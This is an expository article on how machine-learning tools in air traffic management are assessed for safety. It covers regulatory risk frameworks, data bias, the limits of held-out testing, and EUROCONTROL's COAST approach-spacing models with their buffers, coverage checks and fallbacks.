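# Validating machine-learning tools in air traffic management: fitness for purpose and undetected data bias

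## Air traffic tools that learn from data, and what it takes to approve one

Air traffic management (ATM) comprises air traffic control, flow management and airspace management, which together keep aircraft apart and traffic flowing. A controller issues instructions to aircraft and is responsible for maintaining the separation minimum, the smallest distance, height difference or time that the rules allow between two aircraft. A traffic manager balances demand against capacity across many flights but does not direct individual aircraft. Both usually work for an air navigation service provider, which is overseen by a regulator. Europe has 37 providers, which run 60 control centres in total. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is both provider and regulator. Its Air Traffic Organization runs the service, and a separate office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service,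 supervises it independently, as set out in the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026).

Controllers and traffic managers have long used software whose rules engineers wrote by hand. A machine-learning tool instead learns its rules from recorded traffic. For example, a hand-written tool for predicting how long a landing aircraft will occupy the runway is a table that lists a time for each aircraft type and adds a few seconds when the runway is wet. To build the learned version, developers collect records of several years of landings. Each record contains the circumstances (aircraft type, wind, runway state, time of day) and a label, which is the recorded answer the model has to reproduce. Here the label is the number of seconds until the aircraft was clear of the runway. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are close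 to the labels. The model may learn that a headwind shortens the landing roll, or that one airline's crews tend to take a late exit, without anyone writing a rule for either. A more accurate prediction lets a controller bring the next aircraft in a little closer, so the runway can handle more landings per hour.

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) Framework for Improving Trust in Automated ATM Tools* (Sanchez Hernandez, Ayo and Panagiotakopoulos, 2021) listed uses of machine learning in air traffic management, from delay forecasts to conflict detection and runway occupancy, and found a gap between the growing number of papers and what providers had put into operation. Many of the studies used data from a limited set of routes, seasons, aircraft types and weather, so their results hold only for similar traffic. Approval was also an obstacle, because aviation built its assurance methods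 for deterministic systems with known risks.

### The approval of a conventional change

A provider that wants to install new software must first show that the change is safe enough. The FAA's procedure has five phases: describe the system, identify the hazards, analyse the risk of each, assess whether that risk is acceptable, and treat it. Risk combines the severity of a hazard's effect with its likelihood.

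Severity measures how close an event comes to an accident. A minor event leaves ample time or distance. A major event could end in an accident if nobody acted, but people can manage it before an accident becomes imminent. A hazardous event leaves little or no time to recognise the threat, and a catastrophic event is an accident with at least one death. In the FAA's examples for two aircraft in the air, a separation of more than 500 feet is minor, 100 to 500 feet is major, and under 100 feet is hazardous.

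Analysts estimate likelihood by dividing the expected number of occurrences by the number of operations or hours in which aircraft are exposed to the hazard. The FAA sorts the result into bands.

| Likelihood of the effect | Rate per operation or hour |
|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 1,000 or more |
| Probable | from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 1,000 |
| Remote | from 1 in 10 million up to 1 in 100,000 |
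| Extremely remote | from 1 in 1 billion up to 1 in 10 million |
| Extremely improbable | below 1 in 1 billion |

The provider cannot make a change that carries a high risk until it reduces that risk. A catastrophic effect counts as medium risk, which is acceptable, only if it is extremely improbable. Even then, the risk is high if the effect can result from a single failure or from several failures with a common cause. The FAA's example of a common cause is a pair of redundant computers that run the same software and so share its bugs.

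The manual *Functional Hazard Assessment*, which is older European guidance, summarized the analysis as a safety objective, the maximum acceptable frequency of a hazard. European rules have since replaced the objective with safety criteria, which the provider derives from the change being assessed.

Software does not fit this arithmetic well, because a programming error does not occur at a measurable rate as disk wear does, but whenever its triggering conditions recur. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid assigning software a failure probability. They instead require more rigorous development for software that could cause more severe effects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes this approach in *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019), its accepted means of complying with the rules for air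 traffic services. The provider may give each piece of software an assurance level that matches the worst credible effect of a malfunction. The level determines, among other things, which checks someone other than the developer must perform. One of the standards EASA lists for this purpose is RTCA's DO-278A, *Software Integrity Assurance Considerations for Communication, Navigation, Surveillance and Air Traffic Management* (2011), which applies to ground systems. Its level AL1 corresponds to catastrophic effects and AL2 to hazardous ones, according to a technical note by LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools.

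Much of the rigour lies in tracing requirements. EASA expects evidence that the software requirements are correct and complete, that each one traces to a higher requirement or is justified separately, that the software complies with them, and that it contains no functions that harm safety. For the hand-written runway table, the chain is short. The hazard is that the displayed time is too short and the next aircraft arrives over an occupied runway. Engineers derive a requirement from this hazard, such as adding ten seconds when the runway is wet. A programmer implements it in one line of code, and a tester runs wet-runway cases through that line. An auditor can follow the chain from the hazard to the tests or from the tests back to the hazard.

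The tester's work is verification, which means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that the system, and the requirements themselves, serve the intended use in real conditions. Code that adds ten seconds as required can pass every test and still fail validation if ten seconds are not enough on this particular runway.

Under EASA's rules, only the air traffic service provider can identify the hazards, because they depend on how people use the software. A supplier can contribute evidence, but the provider assembles the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property for a stated use. The regulator reviews only some of the changes it is notified of, and chooses them by risk. EASA's *CRD to NPA 2014-13* (2014), the agency's response to public comments on the rules, lists this discretion among the most contentious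 issues of the consultation. The provider keeps monitoring after approval. The FAA expects monitoring to last a fairly short time when staff only need to get used to a new procedure, and possibly several years when the change concerns separation criteria.

### Where learning breaks the chain

The learned runway tool's response to a wet runway is spread over parameters that nobody wrote, so no single line of code adds ten seconds. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that engineers cannot establish the relationship between a requirement and the learned parameters. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) adds that because the parameters come from the training data, anyone who wants to trace them to a requirement has to trace the data to it as well. Part of the specification is therefore in the training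 data rather than the requirements document. If developers collected landings mostly in dry weather, the tool's rule for a wet runway comes from the few wet landings in the data, and no engineer reviewed that rule.

One proposal in that survey would put training data under the same controls as aeronautical design data, but it does not detail how to validate the finished model against performance requirements. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, calls the existing requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying such systems. EASA is drafting guidelines to fill this gap.

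The main new instrument is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a learned tool should work. For the runway tool, it would list runways, aircraft types, runway states and ranges of wind and visibility. Developers of self-driving cars build an ODD from scenarios. For aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes defining it through the parameters of the data. In principle, developers can then check coverage by counting the records in each part of the domain. They usually find that many parts have few records. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), a study of aircraft structures, points out that the number of data points needed to cover the conditions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Five variables with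 ten bands each give 100,000 combinations. An airport with 200,000 landings a year would average two per combination, and in practice most landings fall into the common ones. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers have also had little help in drawing up an ODD.

A list of ranges is still not enough, because frequency matters too. A model that no longer learns after release always gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are systematic: it is either always right or always wrong in given circumstances. Pai therefore defines its probability of failure as

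$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

where $\Pr(x)$ is the frequency of input $x$ in use, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model $f$ answers wrongly for that input and 0 otherwise. Suppose the runway tool is wrong for one aircraft type in heavy rain and right everywhere else. At an airport where such landings are 1 in 10,000, it fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Move it to an airport where they are 1 in 200 and the rate is fifty times higher, with the model unchanged.

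The formula gives a learned component a failure rate that engineers can compare with a safety target. Pai works through the example of a cockpit system that warns crews of no-entry signs on the airfield. The safety assessment allows one lost warning per 1,000 flight hours. The budget for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, which Pai halves to 2 × 10⁻⁴ by assuming, among other things, two signs per flight. He notes that the available guidance does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from such a budget.

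His example is an easy case because a failed warning is only a minor event, as the pilot's own lookout remains the main barrier. For more serious effects, testing alone becomes impractical. By a standard statistical rule, *n* independent trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 10 million takes 30 million failure-free landings under the conditions of use, or 150 years at the airport with 200,000 landings a year. A learned tool lacks the traced requirements that justified confidence in conventional software, and statistical testing can compensate only where the permitted failure rate is not too low. The provider can keep that rate higher by adding other protection around the model, so that a wrong output does not produce the effect by itself.

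### The contrast with a shopping recommender

An online shop's recommender is also a learned system, but its developers need almost none of this. They release a new version to some customers, compare average sales with the old version and keep the better one. If it recommends snow boots in July, the customer ignores them, and if enough customers complain, the developers correct it. Average sales are a sensible measure here because errors do little harm and gains on many customers outweigh losses on a few.

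A collision would outweigh any number of landings that the runway tool had spaced a few seconds closer together. Controllers also have less time to catch an error than retail customers, who can return a pair of boots weeks later. A controller who notices that an aircraft is still on the runway has only until the next one crosses the threshold.

The shop's errors are also common enough to count within a day, whereas a dangerous combination of aircraft, weather and traffic may not appear in the records at all. The FAA warns its analysts that a severe outcome can still happen at a facility where it has never occurred, since the facility may not yet have experienced the conditions that would lead to it. Waiting for complaints doesn't work here, and the FAA has providers set their monitoring targets on milder events, such as unauthorised vehicles on taxiways, instead of on the worst outcome.

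Finally, while the shop has only itself to convince, the provider has to convince its own safety staff, in many cases the regulator, and the controllers, who can ignore the figure on the screen. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA ruled out any lowering of safety expectations because of AI.

### Decision support can still be safety-critical

A tool that only advises the controller, who makes the decision, can still be safety-critical. Developers often describe such tools, accurately, as decision support. The FAA's severity examples distinguish the loss of a service from a malfunction in which the service keeps running but gives wrong information.

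| Service | Service lost | Service wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Glide-slope beam guiding a landing in cloud | minimal | catastrophic |
| En-route navigation beacons, in cloud | minimal or none | major |
| Information on adverse weather | minimal or none | major, if it misses or misplaces the weather |
| Alerts to controllers | major | minimal or none, if the alarm is false |

Every service in the table only informs a person, who then acts, so the danger of a failure depends on whether that person can tell that something is wrong. A false glide slope is more dangerous than a lost one, because the pilot may follow it into the ground instead of abandoning the approach and trying again. With alerts, a missing alert is more dangerous than a false one, because the user cannot distinguish a failed alarm from a safe situation.

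Learned tools tend to fail in ways that are hard to notice. The runway model will display a plausible number for an aircraft unlike any in its data, unless its developers have built in a check on the input. The user may then accept the number without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. The EU's AI Act expects the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of this tendency. Slides from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, quote the passage.

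Practitioners' views of where the danger lies do not necessarily match the table. Sanchez Hernandez and colleagues surveyed 34 experts, including controllers, airport specialists and software developers. The respondents trusted AI less for selecting and carrying out actions than for gathering and analysing information. They trusted it equally for long-range planning and live operations. The sample was small and drawn from around a single project, so it is limited evidence. Still, both views are somewhat questionable, because misleading information enters during analysis and the setting largely determines how much harm it can do.

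Fitness for purpose means being good enough for a stated task, user and set of conditions, rather than accurate in general. Suppose a runway tool's estimates are usually within five seconds but occasionally off by thirty. That may be adequate for a traffic manager estimating how many landings the runway can take this afternoon, because unrelated errors largely cancel over forty arrivals. The same tool may be unfit for a controller judging the gap behind one particular aircraft. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) accordingly calls for assurance of fitness for both the learned component and the system around it, which in a control room includes the display, the procedures and the person using the tool.

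### Kinds of data bias

Data bias is a systematic difference between what the data show and what the tool will meet or should do. Representativeness is the related measure of how closely the data match the conditions of use, rare ones included. For road traffic, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) distinguishes sampling bias, measurement bias and societal bias, by which it means historical inequities that the data carry forward. Air traffic records need a somewhat different list, mainly because controllers are steering the traffic while the recorders run. For the runway tool it looks like this:

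- Under-represented conditions: the airport has snow on four days a year, so the records hold very few landings on a slippery runway.
- Labels that record habit: crews of the home airline roll to the last exit because it is nearest their terminal, and the model learns this as the time their aircraft need.
- Missing variables: a closed exit adds fifteen seconds, but the records do not show which exits were open.
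- Records shaped by earlier interventions: at busy hours controllers ask crews to hurry off the runway, so the recorded times are short.
- Change over time: the main airline replaces its fleet with aircraft that brake differently.

These biases distort the predictions in different directions. The habit of rolling to the last exit makes the predicted times too long, which wastes capacity but harms nobody. The controllers' interventions make them too short. Because time of day is one of its inputs, the model learns that aircraft clear the runway quickly at rush hour, when controllers are asking crews to hurry. A controller who sees a comfortably short predicted time may stop asking, which removes the reason the times were short, and the aircraft then take their normal, longer time.

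### Why a held-out test misses a shared bias

Developers commonly test a model on data kept back from training. In the basic procedure that Lacasa and colleagues describe, developers split one dataset into a training set and a test set that share no records, and they assume that the dataset is free of error. The test is good at exposing a model that has memorised its training records without learning a pattern that applies to new data. But both sets come from the same recording, so any bias in that recording is present in both.

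Let $g(x)$ be the correct answer in circumstances $x$, and $b(x)$ the bias in the recorded label, so the label is $g(x) + b(x)$. A successfully trained model $f$ reproduces the labels closely, so $f(x) \approx g(x) + b(x)$. The test compares $f(x)$ with held-out labels that contain the same $b(x)$, so the measured error is close to zero. It therefore misses the error that matters in use, $f(x) - g(x)$, which is about $b(x)$. Suppose an aircraft needs 60 seconds when nobody hurries it, but takes 50 at rush hour because a controller does. The model predicts 50 for rush hour and gets a perfect score because the held-out label is also 50. More records of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. Lacasa and colleagues suggest attaching an uncertainty interval to each data point, which helps with random measurement error, but here the interval would be centred on the biased value.

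A held-out test can also miss errors in conditions that are absent from the records. The test estimates Pai's sum with the frequencies found in the records, where a missing condition has a frequency of zero, so the tool can be wrong in every such case without affecting the score. Rare conditions have little effect on the score. If 20 of 100,000 test landings took place on snow, and the model is wrong on all 20 but right on the rest, it is still right 99.98% of the time. A subgroup error rate, the share of wrong outputs within one kind of case, would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to group the snow landings and had enough of them to count. If the records omit a closed exit, the resulting errors appear in the test as unexplained scatter, with no sign that they all fall on the days of the repair work.

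Splitting the data at random hides change over time, because the training and test sets both contain data from every year. Training on the earlier years and testing on the latest one exposes changes that have already happened, but not future ones, such as a new fleet arriving next spring.

Before relying on a tool, a provider can also try shadow running, in which the tool processes live data but its output does not affect traffic. This tests the tool under new conditions and recent changes. It does not reveal the rush-hour bias, because controllers still hurry crews off the runway as they did in the recorded data, so the predictions still look right. Exposing that error takes evidence from outside the routine recordings, such as a trial in which controllers do not prompt crews, or a controller who can explain to the developers why crews seem to clear the runway so quickly during busy hours.

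## Spacing aircraft on final approach: EUROCONTROL's COAST

An aircraft in flight leaves two rotating columns of air behind its wings. This wake turbulence can roll an aircraft that follows too closely. On final approach, the straight descent to the runway, the separation minimum is usually a distance that depends on both aircraft. In one European scheme described in *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions* (Cappellazzo, 2025), an Airbus A320 needs 5 nautical miles behind an A380 but only 2 behind a Boeing 757.

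Spacing aircraft by a fixed distance reduces the landing rate in a headwind, because aircraft move more slowly over the ground and take longer to cover the gap. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, gives an example in slides by Llobet Lopez (2021), *Stepping stones towards a safe AI in aviation*. A gap of 5 nautical miles takes 122 seconds in light wind and 141 in strong wind. If every gap were like this, the runway would drop from 29.5 landings an hour to 25.5. Time-based separation keeps the gap at 122 seconds by shortening the distance. The slides give the new distance as 4.6 nautical miles, although the ground speed implied by 141 seconds would give about 4.3, so the example is only approximate. Heathrow's system also slightly increases the distance in still air or a tailwind, according to SESAR Deployment Manager's *Time Based Separation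 at Heathrow Airport*.

Controllers cannot work out a new distance for every pair in their heads, so a separation tool draws two markers on the radar display behind each landing aircraft:

- The final target distance (FTD) is the smallest permitted gap at the moment the leader reaches the end of its approach. It has to satisfy the wake minimum, the radar minimum and the time the leader needs to clear the runway.
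- The initial target distance (ITD) is the larger gap that the pair needs earlier, while the leader is still flying at a set speed such as 160 knots.

The ITD allows for compression, the shrinking of the gap as the leader slows. In Cappellazzo's example, the leader has slowed to 135 knots while the follower is still flying at 160, so the gap closes at 25 knots, or about 0.4 nautical miles a minute.

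If the ITD is too short, the gap falls below the FTD once the leader slows, and the controller can see this on the display. An FTD that is too short is harder to detect because the display still shows the pair as correctly spaced. The follower may fly into a stronger wake than the rules allow, with little height in which to recover, or arrive while the leader is still on the runway and have to abandon the landing. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (2021), which uses COAST as a worked example, states that the controller "has no means to verify" that the FTD is safe.

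The controller remains formally responsible and may leave a larger gap, but EASA acknowledges in its guidance that the minimum now comes from a calculation that controllers lack the information to override, instead of from distance rules they know. EASA therefore classed time-based separation as possibly Level 2 (cooperation between a person and an AI system) rather than Level 1 (assistance). The next edition, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, places the learned part at Level 1B (assistance with decisions). Llobet Lopez's slides classify the choice of separation as low-level automatic decision-making. These labels matter less than the fact that controllers can't check the calculated minimum, so nearly all the evidence for its safety has to come from how developers build and test the models.

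### The time-to-fly model

COAST (Calibration of Optimised Approach Spacing Tool) produces the learned models that the separation tool uses to calculate its markers. *AI for the Aviation Network* (Cramet, 2024) describes it as a EUROCONTROL service that builds models for each airport from that airport's own flight and weather records. The method follows a general framework set out in *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance* (De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, 2022). The framework consists of a predictive strategy, coverage functions, a conservative fallback, a selector that chooses between prediction and fallback, and a validation stage.

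The predictive strategy starts with time-to-fly, the number of seconds an aircraft needs to reach the runway threshold from a given distance. Each recorded landing supplies 80 labels, one for every 250 metres out to 20 kilometres. COAST trains a separate ElasticNet for each distance. An ElasticNet is a linear regression, so it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It also has a penalty that keeps the weights small and sets some to zero. The inputs include aircraft type, wake category, airline, origin airport, runway, time of landing, and profiles of wind, temperature and pressure along the approach.

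The separation tool uses these predictions in reverse. If the rule requires 100 seconds behind the leader, the tool finds the distance from which the follower needs 100 seconds to reach the threshold. For the FTD, prediction errors are dangerous when the follower flies faster than predicted, because it then covers this distance in less than 100 seconds and the displayed gap is too short.

The training data lack some information that would identify such a follower. EASA's list of inputs does not include landing weight, although a heavier aircraft has to approach faster. Airline and origin airport can partly indicate weight on routine flights, but less well for an aircraft that returns soon after take-off with most of its fuel on board.

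Data preparation can also introduce bias. One step EASA describes filters out flights based on their final airspeed. This may remove recording errors but, depending on the threshold, could also remove real fast approaches. Because the filter is applied before the data is split for training and testing, the test set would lack those approaches too.

### The buffer

The time-to-fly model aims for the average, and an average is too short for roughly half of all pairs. De Petris and colleagues define the error rate as the probability that the model underestimates what was needed:

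$$\text{error rate} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}(f(x) < y)\big]$$

Here $x$ describes a pair of aircraft and the conditions, $f(x)$ is the predicted spacing, $y$ is the spacing the pair turned out to need, and $D$ is the distribution of traffic. As in Pai's formula, $\mathbf{1}$ marks an error, in this case a prediction that is too small.

A second model predicts a buffer $b(x)$, which the tool adds to the predicted distance $f(x)$. To train it, developers replay recorded landings and subtract the predicted distance from the distance that would just have met the rule. The buffer model learns to predict a high quantile of these differences. If the provider tolerates a 2% error rate, this is the 0.98 quantile, the value that 98% of the differences do not exceed. For example, if the average prediction for a pair is 3.8 nautical miles and the distance needed was at most 0.3 more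 in 98% of similar cases, the tool would display 4.1.

COAST calculates the buffer with gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model is usually trained to predict the 0.98 quantile by penalising an underestimate 49 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. Unlike a fixed margin, the buffer can be large for unpredictable pairs and small for predictable ones. This is meant to produce what De Petris and colleagues call a homogeneous error rate, one that stays about the same across all kinds of traffic.

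COAST keeps the two models separate, although a single model could predict the buffered distance directly. An engineer can therefore see whether a long displayed gap comes from a slow expected approach or from a large allowance for uncertainty.

### Coverage functions and the hidden subgroup

Suppose a test set contains 9,800 common landings with a 1.5% error rate and 200 rare ones with a 20% error rate. That gives 147 errors among the common landings and 40 among the rare ones, for an overall rate of 1.87%. This is within a 2% target, although one in five of the rare landings had too little space.

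Coverage functions look for such cases by calculating subgroup error rates. For a subgroup $X_i$, such as all landings of one aircraft type, the function is

$$cv_i = \mathbf{1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D\,\mid\, x\in X_i}\big[\mathbf{1}(f(x)+b(x)<y)\big] < \alpha\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate. The function equals 1, and the subgroup counts as covered, if the buffered prediction is too small in fewer than a share $\alpha$ of its cases. Developers estimate this on records that they did not use to train either model. In effect, the coverage functions derive the operational design domain from the data, and EASA expects applicants to document such a domain.

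If the 200 rare landings all belong to one aircraft type, that type's coverage function equals 0 and the selector sends it to the fallback. The method is weaker for combinations of features. In COAST, a flight is covered if its airline and its aircraft type are each covered. A pair is covered if both flights, the runway, and the combination of leader category, follower category and wind are all covered. The selector therefore does not check an individual aircraft type together with the wind. De Petris and colleagues acknowledge that treating features as independent is a strong and usually unrealistic assumption.

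The following invented figures split the same 187 errors by aircraft type and wind.

| | Strong headwind | Other winds | All winds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 40 of 200 (20%) | 38 of 3,800 (1.0%) | 78 of 4,000 (1.95%) |
| Other types | 38 of 3,800 (1.0%) | 71 of 2,200 (3.2%) | 109 of 6,000 (1.8%) |
| All types | 78 of 4,000 (1.95%) | 109 of 6,000 (1.8%) | 187 of 10,000 (1.87%) |

Every total is below 2%, so checks on aircraft type alone and on wind alone would pass. The selector would then use the learned models for type A in a strong headwind, where they fail one time in five. COAST's check on wake categories and wind might catch this, but not if type A is a small part of its category.

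De Petris and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a harmless case. An airline flies a common aircraft type that the model predicts well and a rare type that it predicts badly. The model's errors on the rare type cause the whole airline to lose coverage, so flights that the model could have handled get extra space and the runway loses some capacity. In the table, the same assumption gives a pair of aircraft too little space.

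Checking combinations would fix both problems, but each combination contains fewer records. Experts therefore choose which subgroups to check, based on operational experience and on which inputs influence the model most. However, an input can have little influence because the model has failed to learn its effect, so ranking inputs by influence may lead experts to overlook this failure.

### How many landings a subgroup needs

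The 3/*n* rule for failure-free trials gives about 150 cases for a 2% limit at 95% confidence. For the exact number, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases at a true rate of 2% has to be 5% or less:

$$0.98^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

The subgroup therefore needs 149 cases without an error. If one error occurs, it needs 236 cases.

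An aircraft type that lands twice a week takes about 17 months to make 149 landings. Only the records set aside for the coverage check count, so if these are a quarter of the days, reaching 149 takes nearly six years. If the landings are also divided evenly among five wind bands, reaching 149 in each band takes almost 30 years, and the airline may have retired the aircraft by then.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the cases are not fully independent. COAST pairs landings on the same runway within a certain time, whether or not the aircraft followed one another. One flight can appear in several pairs, so 149 pairs might contain only 50 landings of the rare type. Flights on the same day also share the weather.

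The zero-error test is also hard to pass. A subgroup with a true error rate of 1%, half the 2% limit, has only a 22% chance of having no errors in 149 cases. Larger samples help only if the true rate is below the limit, and the buffer model is designed to produce a rate of exactly 2%. A perfectly calibrated subgroup would therefore fail a strict test at 95% confidence about 95% of the time, however many records it had. Developers can design the buffer for a lower error rate than the one they have to demonstrate, which reduces capacity somewhat, or they can accept weaker evidence. In COAST, a feature counts as covered when the statistical bounds on its error rate are "close enough to the design criteria". That tolerance is part of the safety argument, and a regulator would need to see its value.

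### The conservative fallback

COAST uses simpler models for pairs that are not covered. To estimate time-to-fly, it combines the average airspeed recorded for the aircraft type and surface headwind band with the wind expected along the approach. If the type is too rare for an average, COAST uses the worst behaviour recorded in the type's wake category. According to EASA, this fallback assumes a slow leader and a fast follower, the combination that closes the gap most. The buffer is a high quantile of past buffers for the leader's type, the follower's category and the headwind band.

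The selector is a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions about coverage. It contains no machine learning, so engineers can test it conventionally. For each case, it uses either the learned models or the fallback, never a mix. A new aircraft type has no coverage at first, so the selector uses the fallback.

De Petris and colleagues write that the fallback preserves safety with little loss of capacity because uncovered pairs are rare. The claim about capacity is plausible at a busy airport with a uniform fleet, but the claim about safety needs more support. The fallback draws on the same recordings as the learned models, so it can inherit their biases, and it has the least data where the tool relies on it most. With 30 recorded pairs in a group, even a buffer equal to the largest recorded shortfall would be too small for the next pair about once in 31 times, or 3.2%. Later flights could likewise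 exceed the worst behaviour recorded in a category. Reverting to the ordinary distance-based minimum would remove this dependence on the recordings but reduce capacity more.

Fallback design has advanced most where engineers know the right answer for every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) examines collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots how to turn, climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. A table defines the correct advice for each situation. The raw table for the full system takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but a current flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong.

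Their solution, a safety net, works as follows:

1. Engineers run the trained network on every entry in the table.
2. They store the entries that it gets wrong in a small lookup table.
3. In flight, the computer checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the entries and the lookup table supplied the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. These were simplified open-source systems, and the horizontal version held both aircraft at one constant speed. The full tables are up to 10,000 times larger.

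The combined system matches the original table at every point on its grid. This guarantee does not cover situations between grid points or show that the table's advice is good. An earlier version of the method checked continuous regions instead of points, but for a much narrower range of encounters.

COAST cannot use this kind of safety net because no table gives the true spacing requirement for every aircraft pair and wind condition. Its developers can estimate how often the model fails within a group, but they cannot list the individual failures in advance. A fallback can also depend on a check of the model's output. EASA's second edition describes a predictor of climb and descent rates whose safety requirements call for checking each prediction and using a standard performance table if the check fails. In COAST, such a check could reject an absurdly short FTD but would miss a plausible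 one that was slightly too short.

### Four sets of data and two rounds of tests

The framework calls for four separate sets of records. Developers use one to train the time-to-fly model, another to train the buffer, a third to define the coverage functions and the fallback, and a fourth for final validation.

Measuring the time-to-fly model's errors on its own training records would understate them and make the buffers too small. COAST still used the same set for both models, which De Petris and colleagues allow when data are scarce. They expect the coverage functions to detect undersized buffers, in which case more traffic would go to the fallback. This protection depends on how well the subgroups are chosen.

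COAST assigns whole days to each set. If developers divided the pairs at random, the same flight could be a leader in a training pair and a follower in a test pair, and the test would no longer be independent. Keeping days together also prevents one afternoon's weather from appearing in both the training and test sets.

The final validation tests the displayed distances, not the separate models behind them, and has two parts. The local test uses unseen records from the same airport and breaks down the errors by pair type and wind. The generic test uses generated inputs, including rare combinations that the airport may never have recorded. Nobody knows the correct spacing for these generated cases, so the developers compare COAST's spacing with that of a simple analytical model based only on aircraft type and wind and calibrated on other data. They expect COAST's spacing to be tighter than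 the simple model's for common cases and more cautious for rare ones.

The developers also retrain the models on slightly altered data to see whether the predictions change much. They test the models on inputs with one feature at the limit of the domain, inputs with most features at the limit, and values absent from the training data.

The generic test is a sensible response to missing records. It can expose an absurd answer or a selector that fails to switch to the fallback, but it cannot confirm that a plausible answer is right. The simple model does not use landing weight either, so both models could give the same short distance for a heavy aircraft.

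### The tolerated error rate and what happens after installation

The 2% in these calculations is an illustrative figure from De Petris and colleagues. In their framework, the provider sets the tolerated rate, subject to the regulator's agreement, and can derive it from how often controllers already leave too little space at that airport. The aim is to remain at least as safe as today. The criteria for COAST come from the safety case for time-based separation.

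Current practice is a reasonable starting point, but matching its error rate does not guarantee the same level of safety. The definition counts a gap that is one second short and one that is 30 seconds short as one error each, so two systems can both have a 2% error rate while one produces much larger shortfalls. At an airport with 200,000 landings a year, 2% would be 4,000 short gaps, which can be acceptable only if nearly all of them are small or something else protects the following aircraft. De Petris and colleagues point to the margin controllers add to the minimum. But the tool's capacity gain comes partly from reducing that margin, since controllers who can see the ITD no longer need to leave a generous gap for compression. A safety case that relies on the old margin would have to show that enough of it remains.

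De Petris and colleagues leave implementation and live monitoring outside the framework. Its coverage functions describe past performance, so they will flag a new aircraft type, which has no records, but not a familiar airline that tells its crews to slow down later on the approach. The airline remains covered, so the selector keeps using the learned models even though the airline's aircraft now arrive sooner than predicted. To detect the change, the provider would have to keep comparing predicted and actual flying times for each subgroup, and set a limit at which coverage ends.

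The separation tools that Cappellazzo describes have live alerts, including warnings about speed, the landing sequence and a follower that is catching up. These alerts help when an aircraft deviates from the plan. But a catch-up warning that uses the displayed distance as its reference would not reveal that the distance itself was too short.

Moving the models to another airport raises the same problem, because runways, fleets and winds differ. Cramet's slides describe retraining at each airport as a remaining constraint. Each airport also needs its own coverage checks and validation, so small airports with few landings need the most effort to gather evidence and benefit least from the models.

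### Departures and measured wakes

De Petris and colleagues applied the framework to two other tools. Optimised Spacing Delivery shows the tower controller a countdown to when the next aircraft can safely be cleared for take-off. Four models predict the time and distance of the take-off roll, the climb and the airspeed, and a buffer covers their combined uncertainty. The developers assumed that the climb and airspeed models do not depend on wind, so they trained both without wind data and relied on the buffer to cover the wind's effects.

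Dynamic pairwise wake separation uses laser measurements of earlier arrivals' wakes. One model predicts when the wake will have drifted far enough from the runway centreline, another predicts when it will have weakened enough, and the tool uses the shorter time. A third model checks whether the training data contained enough cases in similar wind. If not, the controller uses the ordinary distance-based minimum. This fallback is more independent than COAST's, although the choice to use it depends on a learned model.

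In 2022 both tools had undergone only the local test, without the generated rare cases. Singapore is introducing its own take-off countdown more gradually. According to The Straits Times' *New tool to ensure safe aircraft separation being tested in S'pore* (2026), the authorities are testing a prototype and plan to add AI capabilities when they build the tool into a new air navigation system.

### Claimed gains and current use

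De Petris and colleagues say a separation tool with COAST allows up to 5% more landings at peak times in light wind, and more in strong wind. For a runway that handles 40 landings an hour, 5% is two more, which means cutting the average interval from 90 seconds to just under 86. They do not describe an operational trial that supports the figure. SESAR JU, the European research partnership that funded the work, describes the benefits more generally in *Enhanced optimised runway delivery for arrivals (eORD) with machine learning*, listing higher throughput and a "potential positive impact on safety". SESAR JU's *Separation delivery tool increases capacity in the arrival stream* describes seven simulation exercises that tested the version without machine learning for airports in France, Denmark, Spain and Austria.

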